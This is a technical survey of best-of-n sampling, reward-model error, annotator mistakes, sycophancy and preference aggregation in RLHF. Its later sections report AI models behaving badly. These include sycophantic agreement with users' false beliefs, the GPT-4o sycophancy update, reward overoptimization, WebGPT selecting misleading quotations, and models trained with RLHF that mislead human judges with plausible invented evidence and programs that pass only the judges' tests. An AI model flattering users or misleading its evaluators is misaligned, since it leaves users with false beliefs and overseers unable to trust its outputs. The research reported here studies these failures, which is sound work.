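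The main objection to pessimism is that it gives up real improvements. Yu and colleagues call it overly conservative because it penalizes all unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. With ArmoRM and Mistral-7B, pessimism gained 10 points less than best-of-n, which supports this objection. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be too cautious when the reward model already scores good responses too low.

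### Why tuned best-of-n did well at mathematics

Although pessimism has a better guarantee, it didn't clearly beat tuned best-of-n in the experiments. Huang and colleagues think this is because an answer to these problems is either right or wrong.

When the better policy keeps only the correct answers, it makes all of them more likely by the same factor. The loss from missing good responses then shrinks exponentially, roughly as e^(−n/C), because all correct answers are equally good and the loss occurs only when none is drawn. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound for best-of-n is now lowest at about 50 candidates, where it is 0.08 instead of 0.19. Fewer candidates are needed, so wrong scores do less harm.

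Graded quality can be harder for best-of-n. For example, 0.1 percent of a better policy's output might be responses that it writes 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does. These responses add only 1 to C, but best-of-n must sample around 1,000 responses to produce them as often as the better policy does. Sampling that many exposes it to more of the reward model's errors.

Huang and colleagues expect pessimism to have a clearer advantage if graders also check the reasoning behind each answer. They tried the methods on 128 open-ended AlpacaEval questions too, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to show which method was better.

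### Best-of-n judged by win rate

Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring success differently. They define regret as a shortfall in win rate against the reference policy, and they judge the reward model by its pairwise error, the share of response pairs that it orders differently from the true reward. A pair that is tied under only one of the two rewards counts as half an error.

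One reason to prefer pairwise error is that doubling every score changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-n selects. A low error on one measure doesn't guarantee a low error on the other. If many responses are almost equally good, tiny scoring errors can reorder them, so the pairwise error is large even though the squared error is very small.

Suppose the better policy makes no response more than m times as likely as the reference policy does. The proof by Sriraman and Block then bounds the win-rate regret of best-of-n by

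(m + n)·(pairwise error) + ½·e^(−n/m).

If the better policy picks at random from the best tenth of responses, m is 10 and its win rate is 95 percent. With a pairwise error of 0.001, best-of-40's win rate is at most 6 percentage points lower, or at least 89 percent. With 1,000 candidates, the bound on this shortfall exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. When the better policy makes some responses more than m times as likely, the excess probability adds to the regret.

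Sriraman and Block also prove that no selection method can guarantee much less regret than this in general. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Choosing too large an n is still risky, as the formula shows.

They also give a lower bound on the number of candidates that holds even with a perfect reward model. Suppose a share 1/m of responses are good and the rest are equally bad. A sample of n contains no good response with probability (1 − 1/m)ⁿ, and each such failure lowers the win rate by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With m = 10, keeping the expected regret below 0.05 requires at least 22 candidates.

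This theory fits school mathematics less well than it fits chat. If 10 percent of answers are correct, 82 percent of pairs contain two correct or two incorrect answers, which are tied under the true reward. A reward model that gives every response a slightly different score gets half an error for each of these pairs. Its pairwise error is therefore at least 0.41, which makes the bound useless even if the model scores every correct answer above every wrong one.

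### Choosing at random from the top

Sriraman and Block propose a way to avoid the decline at large n. The developer fixes a fraction 1/m, and the system draws n candidates, keeps the top 1/m by score, and returns one of these at random. For n up to m, only one candidate is kept, so the method is identical to best-of-n. Beyond that, increasing n estimates the top fraction more accurately without pushing the choice toward more extreme scores.

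With m = 100, for example, a sample of 100 leaves one response, which wins 99.0 percent of the time if the reward model is also the judge. A sample of 10,000 leaves 100 responses, and a random one of these wins 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for best-of-10,000. Top-fraction selection therefore wins about half a percentage point less often, but it never makes a response more than 100 times as likely, however large n is. This limits the harm from wrong scores to m times the pairwise error instead of n times.

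In the mathematics example with the overrated wrong answers, choosing from the top 10 percent of a large sample gives a correct answer 99 percent of the time, slightly better than pessimism with β = 0.05. The fraction still needs tuning, because choosing from the top 1 percent gives a correct answer 90 percent of the time, and the top 0.1 percent contains only overrated wrong answers.

Choosing at random from a top fraction of responses ignores the size of their scores, so it can avoid some errors that affect pessimism. Suppose 98 percent of responses are ordinary and score 0, 1.99 percent are excellent but score only 0.1, and 0.01 percent are terrible but score 1. Random choice from the top 2 percent returns a terrible response 0.5 percent of the time. Pessimism gives terrible responses more weight because they score higher, and returns one 4.8 percent of the time even with the best β for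 win rate. Sriraman and Block prove that examples of this kind can make the ratio between the two methods' regrets arbitrarily large. They ran no experiments, so it isn't clear how often real reward models produce such scores.

The guarantees are also weaker when the opponent is a different model, as in AlpacaEval. If the opponent writes some responses up to L times as often as the reference policy does, the loss from wrong scores is multiplied by L. For a much stronger opponent, L could be enormous. More candidates may also be needed. With m = 100, the part of the bound that depends on sample size falls to about 0.01 with 100 candidates against the reference policy, but reaching the same value against another opponent may take a million.

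### When rare responses matter

The two theories differ on best-of-n mainly because expected reward gives more weight than win rate to rare, very valuable responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a true reward of 100, and the rest have rewards between 0 and 1. A policy that always answers at the 99th percentile has a win rate of 99 percent and an expected reward of at most 1. Another policy returns a response with a reward of 100 half the time and a random response otherwise. Its win rate is only 75 percent, but its expected reward is about 50.

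The problems that Huang and colleagues use to show that best-of-n is suboptimal depend on rare responses with a large effect on expected reward. Such responses hardly affect the win rate, since beating an opponent by a huge margin still counts as one win. Sriraman and Block also prove that if rewards have no upper limit, a reward model with a tiny pairwise error can still lead to an arbitrarily large loss of expected reward.

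Win rate is a sensible measure for everyday chat, where one brilliant answer doesn't make up for many mediocre ones. Expected reward is better when the stakes vary and someone can quantify them. A system that gives dangerous medical advice once in 1,000 answers loses at most 0.1 percentage points of win rate, although that answer may matter more than the other 999. Expected reward is also the natural choice in a search for new drugs or research ideas, where one great success can make up for many failures.

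When mathematics answers are graded only as right or wrong, accuracy and win rate against the reference policy rank the methods in the same order, because each additional percentage point of accuracy adds exactly half a point of win rate.

### A method that doesn't get worse can still fall short

Pessimism and top-fraction selection make it safe to increase n, but as n goes to infinity they converge to fixed distributions that still include some of the reward model's mistakes, rather than to the best response. In the mathematics example, choosing from the top tenth gives a wrong answer 1 percent of the time, whether there are 10,000 candidates or 10 billion. Reducing this to 0.1 percent would require making overrated answers ten times rarer, through either a better reward model or a policy that writes fewer of them.

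Pessimism's guaranteed level of accuracy doesn't fall as n grows. Huang and colleagues note that its actual accuracy can still fall if it starts above that level, although it can't fall below it.

Choosing from a smaller top fraction of responses lets the system find rarer and better ones, but it also multiplies the harm from wrong scores. For regret to approach zero against ever better policies, the fraction has to shrink and the reward model's error has to shrink even faster, and increasing n alone does not cause either.

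This matters most for difficult problems. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, an exact checker needs about 30,000 candidates to have a 95 percent chance of finding a correct answer. For a reward model with ε = 0.01 and a better policy with C = 10,000, the floor is 0.25, a quarter of the reward's range, and sampling more candidates does not lower it.

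## Annotators who make mistakes or can be misled

Researchers can see when a reward model is wrong on mathematics problems with known answers. Most chatbot questions have no answer key, so the reward model has to learn from people's judgments, and people make mistakes too. Some mistakes are random, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong response. Others are systematic, as when most annotators wrongly believe that rice keeps for ten days. More labels average out the random mistakes but make the reward model reproduce the systematic ones more closely.

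### Random mistakes cost labels

Suppose annotators record the opposite of what they meant with probability e. If a share p of error-free labels would favor A over C, the share of actual labels that does so is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

If annotators mislabel each comparison with probability e, their mistakes multiply the distance between the share of labels favoring a response and an even split by 1 − 2e. In a sample of N labels, chance can easily move that share by about 1/√N, so detecting a preference takes roughly 1/distance² labels. Annotators who make mistakes therefore have to supply 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as those who don't.

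If 73 percent of error-free labels favor A, about 19 labels are enough to distinguish this preference from an even split. If annotators flip a quarter of their labels, the share falls to 61.5 percent and the number of labels needed rises to about 76.

| Labels flipped (%) | Signal left (1 − 2e) | Labels needed for each error-free one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 25 |
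| 49 | 0.02 | 2,500 |

As long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, the better response in each pair still gets most of the labels, so enough labels reveal the correct order. But the gaps between scores shrink. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a true Bradley-Terry gap of 1 looks like 0.47, and a gap of 4 looks like 1.05. The smaller gaps don't matter for best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning developers may need a weaker KL penalty to get the same effect.

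Random mistakes do little harm when the comparison budget is large. If annotators flip a quarter of 300,000 labels, the full set carries about as much information as 75,000 correct labels. Aouad and colleagues proposed that the gain grows with √log M, which implies that these mistakes lower the achievable gain by only about 6 percent. The experiments with flipped labels suggested that the loss may be larger for trained reward models.

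### Shared mistakes decide the limit

Now suppose that 60 percent of annotators believe the ten-day answer and prefer C to A. A single label is wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority of 11 labels is wrong 75 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 labels is wrong 98 percent of the time. In the formula above, e is greater than one half, so 1 − 2e is negative and extra labels make the wrong order more certain.

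More candidates then make the wrong answer more common. The reference policy writes C 20 percent of the time. If the reward model has learned to rank C first, best-of-4 returns it 59 percent of the time and best-of-16 97 percent.

A very large n can remove the effect of a mistake lower in the ranking. The annotator in the original example ranked the answers A, C, B, D, so C was too high but not at the top. Best-of-4 returns C 42 percent of the time, twice as often as the reference policy does. Best-of-16 returns it 18 percent of the time, and best-of-64 returns it 0.1 percent of the time, because a sample that large nearly always contains A. If the annotator wrongly ranks an answer first, however, best-of-n with a very large n returns that answer almost every time.

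A reward model can sometimes be more accurate than its annotators because it learns what preferred responses have in common rather than memorizing a verdict on each question. If the annotators know the facts about most subjects but not about rice, the reward model may learn to score accurate answers higher. It could then score A above C if it has also learned how long rice keeps. But it learns annotators' mistakes too, most easily those that follow a pattern in the text, such as favoring headings or a confident tone.

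Developers usually check their labels by measuring how often two annotators agree. If each independently makes mistakes at rate e, and every pair has a right answer, their agreement rate is

a = 1 − 2e(1 − e).

If two annotators agree on a fraction a of comparisons, it takes 1/(2a − 1) of their labels to match one error-free label. At 73 percent agreement, annotators are wrong about 16 percent of the time and need to supply 2.2 times as many labels. But this calculation leaves out every mistake that annotators share, such as both thinking that cooked rice keeps for ten days, because shared mistakes don't lower agreement.

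### Summaries and web answers judged by people

In OpenAI's 2019 work on fine-tuning from human preferences, labelers made a shared mistake of this kind by favoring summaries that copied sentences from the original text. The trained model produced summaries that the labelers rated highly but the researchers did not.

To avoid a repeat, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained their labelers much more carefully in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The labelers compared short summaries of Reddit posts, discussed difficult cases with the researchers in a shared chat room, and received regular feedback. Before seeing each post, they wrote down what they understood from the summaries, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

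In the training data, labelers agreed with each other only 72 percent of the time and with the researchers 73 percent. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65 percent on the hardest comparisons to 80 percent on the easiest, but rose to about 95 percent when they discussed the comparisons. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from details that one person overlooked, although people can also talk each other into agreeing.

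The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same policy, which is the kind best-of-n has to make. At 65 percent agreement, the formula gives 3.3 labels as the number needed to match one error-free label.

Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, close to the figure of about 78 percent expected if all the mistakes had been independent random errors. By the same arithmetic, developers get more from labeling three pairs once each, which is worth 1.32 error-free labels in total, than from labeling one pair three times, which is worth 0.72. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair so that they could label as many pairs as possible.

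People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these human labels to the summaries written by the posts' authors 61 percent of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, 43 percent of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues then trained policies against an earlier reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labelers to judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the summaries improved at first and then got worse. With enough optimization, the reward model's predictions became anti-correlated with what people preferred. They also ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 candidates. When they selected summaries by ROUGE, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models.

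The reward model also favored longer summaries more strongly than its labelers did. When someone improved a summary by making it longer, people and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model each preferred the new version 89 percent of the time. When the improved version was shorter, people preferred it 76 percent of the time and the reward model 66 percent.

Checking facts is harder than judging a summary, because the labeler doesn't have all the evidence at hand. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 search the web and quote sources for its answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Labelers judged whether the sources supported each claim instead of researching the claim themselves. Comparing two answers took about ten minutes, and labelers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time and with the researchers 74 percent.

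People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68 percent of the time, and to answers that people had written with the same browser 56 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning helped less, with a win rate of 58 percent against the original model, and adding it to best-of-n brought little further benefit. Nakano and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning overoptimized the reward model more easily than best-of-n did.

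With a perfect judge, best-of-64 would win 98.5 percent of the time. Labelers who are wrong 16 percent of the time would record that as a win rate of about 83 percent. The remaining gap between 83 and 68 percent presumably comes from the reward model's errors and from pairs so close that labelers were more or less guessing.

### How well accuracy predicts best-of-n

Reward models have improved a lot since then. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. The paper's top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84 percent. It scored 97 percent on safety, 85 percent on factual accuracy and 78 percent on mathematics, but only 66 percent on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

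These scores do not measure agreement with annotators. For example, programs checked whether responses followed the precise instructions, and two language models had to agree on whether a response was factually accurate. A reward model could therefore match its annotators' choices perfectly and still score badly because the annotators were wrong. The factual labels could also be wrong where both language models made the same mistake.

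Malik and colleagues then used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and chat. A reward model's average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with its best-of-16 results, and the factual questions were the best predictor. This is good evidence that accuracy matters when n is small. It provides little evidence about n in the thousands, where errors too rare for a benchmark of this size to detect can determine the outcome.

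Accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Among 17 reward models, those that scored from about 50 to 68 percent produced similarly good policies. Some of the top scorers did worse because they came from a different family of models than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse trained policies. One explanation, from the theory of Razin and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning also depends on how widely the rewards are spread.

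### Whether fewer, more consistent labels are better

If annotators contradict themselves, developers could discard the doubtful labels. *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 as the annotator. Seven language models answered 2,714 prompts in 62 languages, and GPT-4 ranked each set of answers five times, with the answers shown in a different random order each time. Only 8.4 percent of the top answers came first in all five rankings.

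Devine then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the best and worst answer to each prompt, using either all the prompts or only those with the most consistent rankings. The table gives average scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of chat tasks, in six languages.

| Prompts used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.42 |
| All | 7.71 |
| Most consistent 75% | 7.78 |
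| Most consistent 50% | 7.91 |
| Most consistent 25% | 7.84 |

A random half of the prompts gave lower scores than the consistent half in every language, so the improvement didn't come only from using less data. The differences were small, though, and so was the dataset, as Devine acknowledges.

Stiennon and colleagues had found the opposite with human labelers. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but leaving them out made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. The two results may be compatible because Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model, which can average over many noisy labels. Devine trained the policy directly to favor one answer over another, and inconsistent rankings often mean the answers are almost equally good. Song and colleagues had a similar problem when their ranking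 loss penalized responses nearly as good as the top-ranked one.

The table also doesn't show the extra work needed to check consistency. Ranking 2,714 prompts five times takes as much work as ranking 13,570 prompts once, and Devine didn't compare the two.

A consistency filter can't remove systematic mistakes, and it may increase their share of the remaining data, because a mistake that an annotator always makes looks like a confident judgment. GPT-4 ranked answers from seven models and gave its own the highest average rank. Its answers may well have been the best, but other research has found that it favors its own writing. Asking it to rank the answers five times instead of once can't distinguish between these explanations.

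### Responses that agree with the user

People also tend to like being agreed with. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its causes in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the dataset that Song and colleagues used. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of responses by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features.

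Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. But the effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also preferred truthful responses, so their preferences favor both truth and agreement, which is a problem when the two conflict.

Sharma and colleagues next ran best-of-n with up to 32 candidates, using the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Selection made the responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But the responses were always more sycophantic than those the same reward model selected when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring. The reward model could apparently identify truthful responses better than its usual scores suggested.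 Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The researchers told a model to agree convincingly with the user's false belief, drew 4,096 responses for each misconception, and selected one. For the most difficult misconceptions, the response selected using the Claude 2 reward model was still sycophantic about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent using a judge that always preferred the truth.

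In about a quarter of the difficult cases, the problem was coverage, because even a perfect judge had no truthful response to choose. In about half, a truthful response was available, but the reward model preferred a sycophantic one. The instruction to be sycophantic makes both figures higher than they would be in ordinary use, but the results also show how much the benefit of a large n depends on the judge.

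The researchers also asked five crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, to compare a truthful correction with a persuasive sycophantic response to each misconception. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers weren't the ones who held the false belief, so users rating replies to their own messages might do worse.

Preference data isn't the only possible source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it in 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. One kind, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. Post-training includes fine-tuning on example answers as well as preference training, so this doesn't show that preference ranking is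 the cause. The researchers also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

There is also some doubt about what these tests measure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that researchers label responses as sycophantic without studying how people perceive them. This objection is weaker for the misconceptions, because those responses are false whether or not anyone finds them flattering.

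### Wrong answers that look right

When Stiennon and colleagues optimized too heavily against their reward model, people could see that the summaries had gotten worse. But if training makes wrong answers more convincing, people may approve of them and so fail to catch the reward model's errors.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect. They trained small open models with reinforcement learning on two kinds of task with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People judged the models' work from before and after training.

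For the reading questions, they tried two reward models. One was a general model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and the other was a task-specific model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed their two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

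The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. Training changed the judgments a lot but barely changed how often the models were correct. The last column of the table covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

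| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before → after (%) | Wrong answers approved, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

With the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more than half the time. If developers used such judgments as new labels, 1 − 2e would be negative, and collecting more of them would move the result further from the truth.

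After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more plausible. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27 percent of the full test set and the original model's passed 58 percent, but only the trained model's program passed the judge's tests.

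The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

A fair objection is that the setup made failure likely, because a reward for passing the two simplest tests encourages programs that pass only simple tests. However, this reward's correlation with people's judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation among those judgments. The reading judges also had little time for passages of about 5,000 tokens, and they were wrong over 40 percent of the time before training began. A confident argument probably sways people more when they can't check it. Wen and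 colleagues didn't test judges of different ability.

They also didn't test best-of-n. It can't produce a new style of argument, but with the same reward and a large n, it could select the most convincing wrong answer among the reference policy's samples.

### An update that users liked

Something similar happened in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

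According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable responses.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

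Both the new reward and the user trial measured whether people liked the responses, so the trial was a poor test of whether the reward had gone wrong. More ratings of the same kind would have made the result more precise but would not have revealed the problem. The expert testers were few, but they judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over concerns about behavior even when user trials look good.

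This was one company's explanation of one incident, given a week after it happened, and the update included several changes. The explanation doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed.

### Better-equipped annotators

Giving annotators more time, better tools and help from AI changes the limit only if it changes the majority's view. If fact-checking lowers the share of annotators who get the rice question wrong from 60 to 51 percent, unlimited labels still lead to the wrong answer. If it lowers the share to 40 percent, they lead to the right one, although reaching it takes 25 times as many labels as it would if annotators made no mistakes.

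Some evidence suggests that equipping annotators better reduces the problem. Researchers in the summarization study agreed far more often after discussing a comparison. Nakano and colleagues report that providing sources made labelers' judgments more accurate and consistent. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, as perfectly equipped annotators would, most of the problem went away.

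Giving annotators more time may not be enough. The annotators whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model in that study had no time limit, yet that model produced the largest rise in the judges' error rate. The reward model's own mistakes could explain part of this.

Tools can also create new weaknesses. Nakano and colleagues warn that labelers who rely on quoted sources reward a model for picking the most convincing quotations, even if those quotations misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Their model once found a source that supported its answer that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

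The most ambitious proposal is to have AI help annotators by writing a critique of each response, generating tests for a program, or arguing the opposite side in a debate. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had rarely tried such methods on errors that mislead people, though Saunders and colleagues did so in a study of AI critiques. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to spot flawed programs. It had been almost perfect on programs from a model deliberately trained to write flawed ones, but it did little better than guessing on programs from a model that had learned by accident to mislead people.

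AI assistants also make errors. In tests by Malik and colleagues in 2025, the best score on factual accuracy was 87 percent. An annotator who combines such a tool with their own knowledge could well do better than either alone. But if every annotator consults the same assistant and trusts it, they will share its mistakes instead of making separate ones. Agreement between annotators would then rise, and developers might take this as a sign that the labels had improved.

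Careful judgments also take a lot of time. At ten minutes each, the 300,000 comparisons in the largest experiment by Aouad and colleagues would take people 50,000 hours. Their law suggests that far fewer would be enough, since cutting the number to 30,000 lowers the achievable gain by only about 10 percent. If annotators used the time saved to check facts, and this corrected even a few mistakes that most of them share, the smaller set of labels could easily be better.

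## Annotators who disagree, and the gap between preferences and values

Annotators who never make mistakes can still disagree, because they want different things. Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe, and the reference policy writes either a chicken curry (A) or a chickpea curry (B), each half the time. Fifty-five percent of the annotators eat meat, and they value the chicken curry at 1 and the chickpea curry at 0.9. The other 45 percent are vegetarians, who value the chicken curry at 0 and the chickpea curry at 1.

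The chickpea curry has a higher average value (0.945 against 0.55), but 55 percent of the labels favor the chicken curry, so a reward model trained on them scores the chicken curry higher. Best-of-n returns the chickpea curry only if all n candidates are chickpea curries, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The average value therefore falls from 0.75 with one candidate to 0.56 with five, when the chickpea curry is returned only 3 percent of the time. Collecting more labels only makes the chicken curry's majority more certain.

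Because the labels don't record strength of preference, the meat-eaters' slight preference counts as much as the vegetarians' strong one.

### A voting rule inside the reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as whether an annotator is a vegetarian. It proves that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another response.

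When the model fits the data as well as possible, the number of wins it predicts for each response equals the number it actually had. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted wins, so a response that won more often must have a higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give every response its own score. If developers instead draw both responses independently from the reference policy, the same reasoning applies, except that opponents that are sampled more often count for more. A response's Borda count is then its win rate against the reference policy.

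With only two responses, the Borda count is a majority vote. With more, the result depends on which other responses are included. Suppose we add a recipe for boiled potatoes, which the meat-eaters rank last and the vegetarians rank between the two curries. The chicken curry wins 55 percent of its comparisons with each of the other dishes. The chickpea curry wins 45 percent against the chicken curry but 100 percent against the potatoes, an average of 72.5 percent, so it moves into first place. If we instead add a lamb curry, which the meat-eaters rank second and the vegetarians rank last, the chicken curry's lead grows, with an average of 77.5 percent to the chickpea curry's 45.

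For a single annotator, the share of other responses that a response beats is its percentile in that person's ranking. The Borda count is the average of these percentiles across annotators. If both groups' values for the other responses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, percentile would equal value, and the Borda counts would be 94.5 percent for the chickpea curry and 55 percent for the chicken curry. A varied set of candidates can therefore make up for the missing information about strength of preference, but only if their values happen to be spread in the right way.

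Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda order matches the order of average values when annotators disagree only through random differences in taste, meaning that each response's deviations from its average are independent and follow the same distribution. The recipes don't meet this condition because the vegetarians all object to the same kind of dish.

In their own higher-stakes example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Students from these families would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits most users slightly, but a few low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

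The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the example with potatoes, the meat-eaters could claim to like the chickpea curry least. It would then win only 45 percent of its comparisons, and the chicken curry would be first again.

Fitting the reward model differently can't fix all this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

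### How much average value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how serious this can get. They define a method's distortion as

(highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve) / (average utility the method achieves),

for the worst possible population of users and with unlimited comparisons. Utility here means how much a person values a response, on a scale from 0 to 1. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of the achievable utility. For the recipes, always answering with the chicken curry gives a ratio of 0.945 / 0.55, or 1.7.

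In their model, each person has their own utilities and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in utility multiplied by a number c that measures how consistently people choose. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) · (1 + e⁻ᶜ) / (1 − e⁻ᶜ).

For large c, this is about c/2.

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons contain no information. Let c be 4, and suppose that 2.03 percent of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The small group nearly always chooses the special response, while the large group is almost indifferent and chooses it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel out, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. But the special response has an average utility of 0.0203,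 about 2.07 times the others' average of 0.0098. A method can only guess which response is special, and with many responses it will almost always guess wrong.

Nash learning from human feedback matches this limit exactly. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat more than half the time, rather than fitting a reward model. RLHF with a single reward model does worse, as does DPO, which is equivalent to it in this analysis. The table gives the guarantees when there is no KL limit.

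| Consistency, c | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 (%) | Distortion of Nash learning, the lowest possible | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98 | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | more than 99.9 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The upper bound for RLHF and DPO may overstate their distortion, but when c is large, their distortion is at least about c, which is twice that of Nash learning.

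When the policy has to stay close to the reference policy, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, while the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with c. Gölz and colleagues give an example in which most comparisons involve a popular response that the reference policy almost never writes. The KL limit keeps the new policy from writing it often, which leaves a choice between two other responses. RLHF scores these two mainly by how often each beats the popular one, and both rarely do. A tiny group with a strong preference can then decide which of them scores higher, even if nearly everyone else would choose the other. If developers also draw the two responses in each comparison in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit even for a fixed c.

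These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires the compared responses to differ greatly from what the reference policy writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, as they often do in practice.

The bounds also show that some inconsistency is useful. When c is 10, the meat-eaters choose the chicken curry only 73 percent of the time, because they barely prefer it, and the vegetarians almost never choose it, so it gets 40 percent of the votes and loses. It wins only when c exceeds about 23. The choices of perfectly consistent annotators don't reveal how strong their preferences are, so the distortion guarantees become worthless as c grows. Careless clicking is a different kind of noise, because it is as common for strong preferences as for weak ones.

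Nash learning doesn't lead to the chickpea curry either. It selects the policy that no other policy beats, and if most annotators choose the chicken curry, that policy always answers with chicken curry.

### Measuring how much people care

Developers could ask annotators to rate each response with a number instead of ranking them. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that fitting a model to these ratings by least squares would recover the average rating. But people use rating scales differently, and two people who like a response equally may give it a 7 and a 9.

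Another possibility is to time the annotators. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. It treats a decision as a random walk that starts at zero and ends at b or −b, each of which stands for one response. The difference in utility makes the walk drift toward the preferred response, so the decision is quick when the preference is strong and can take a long time when it is weak.

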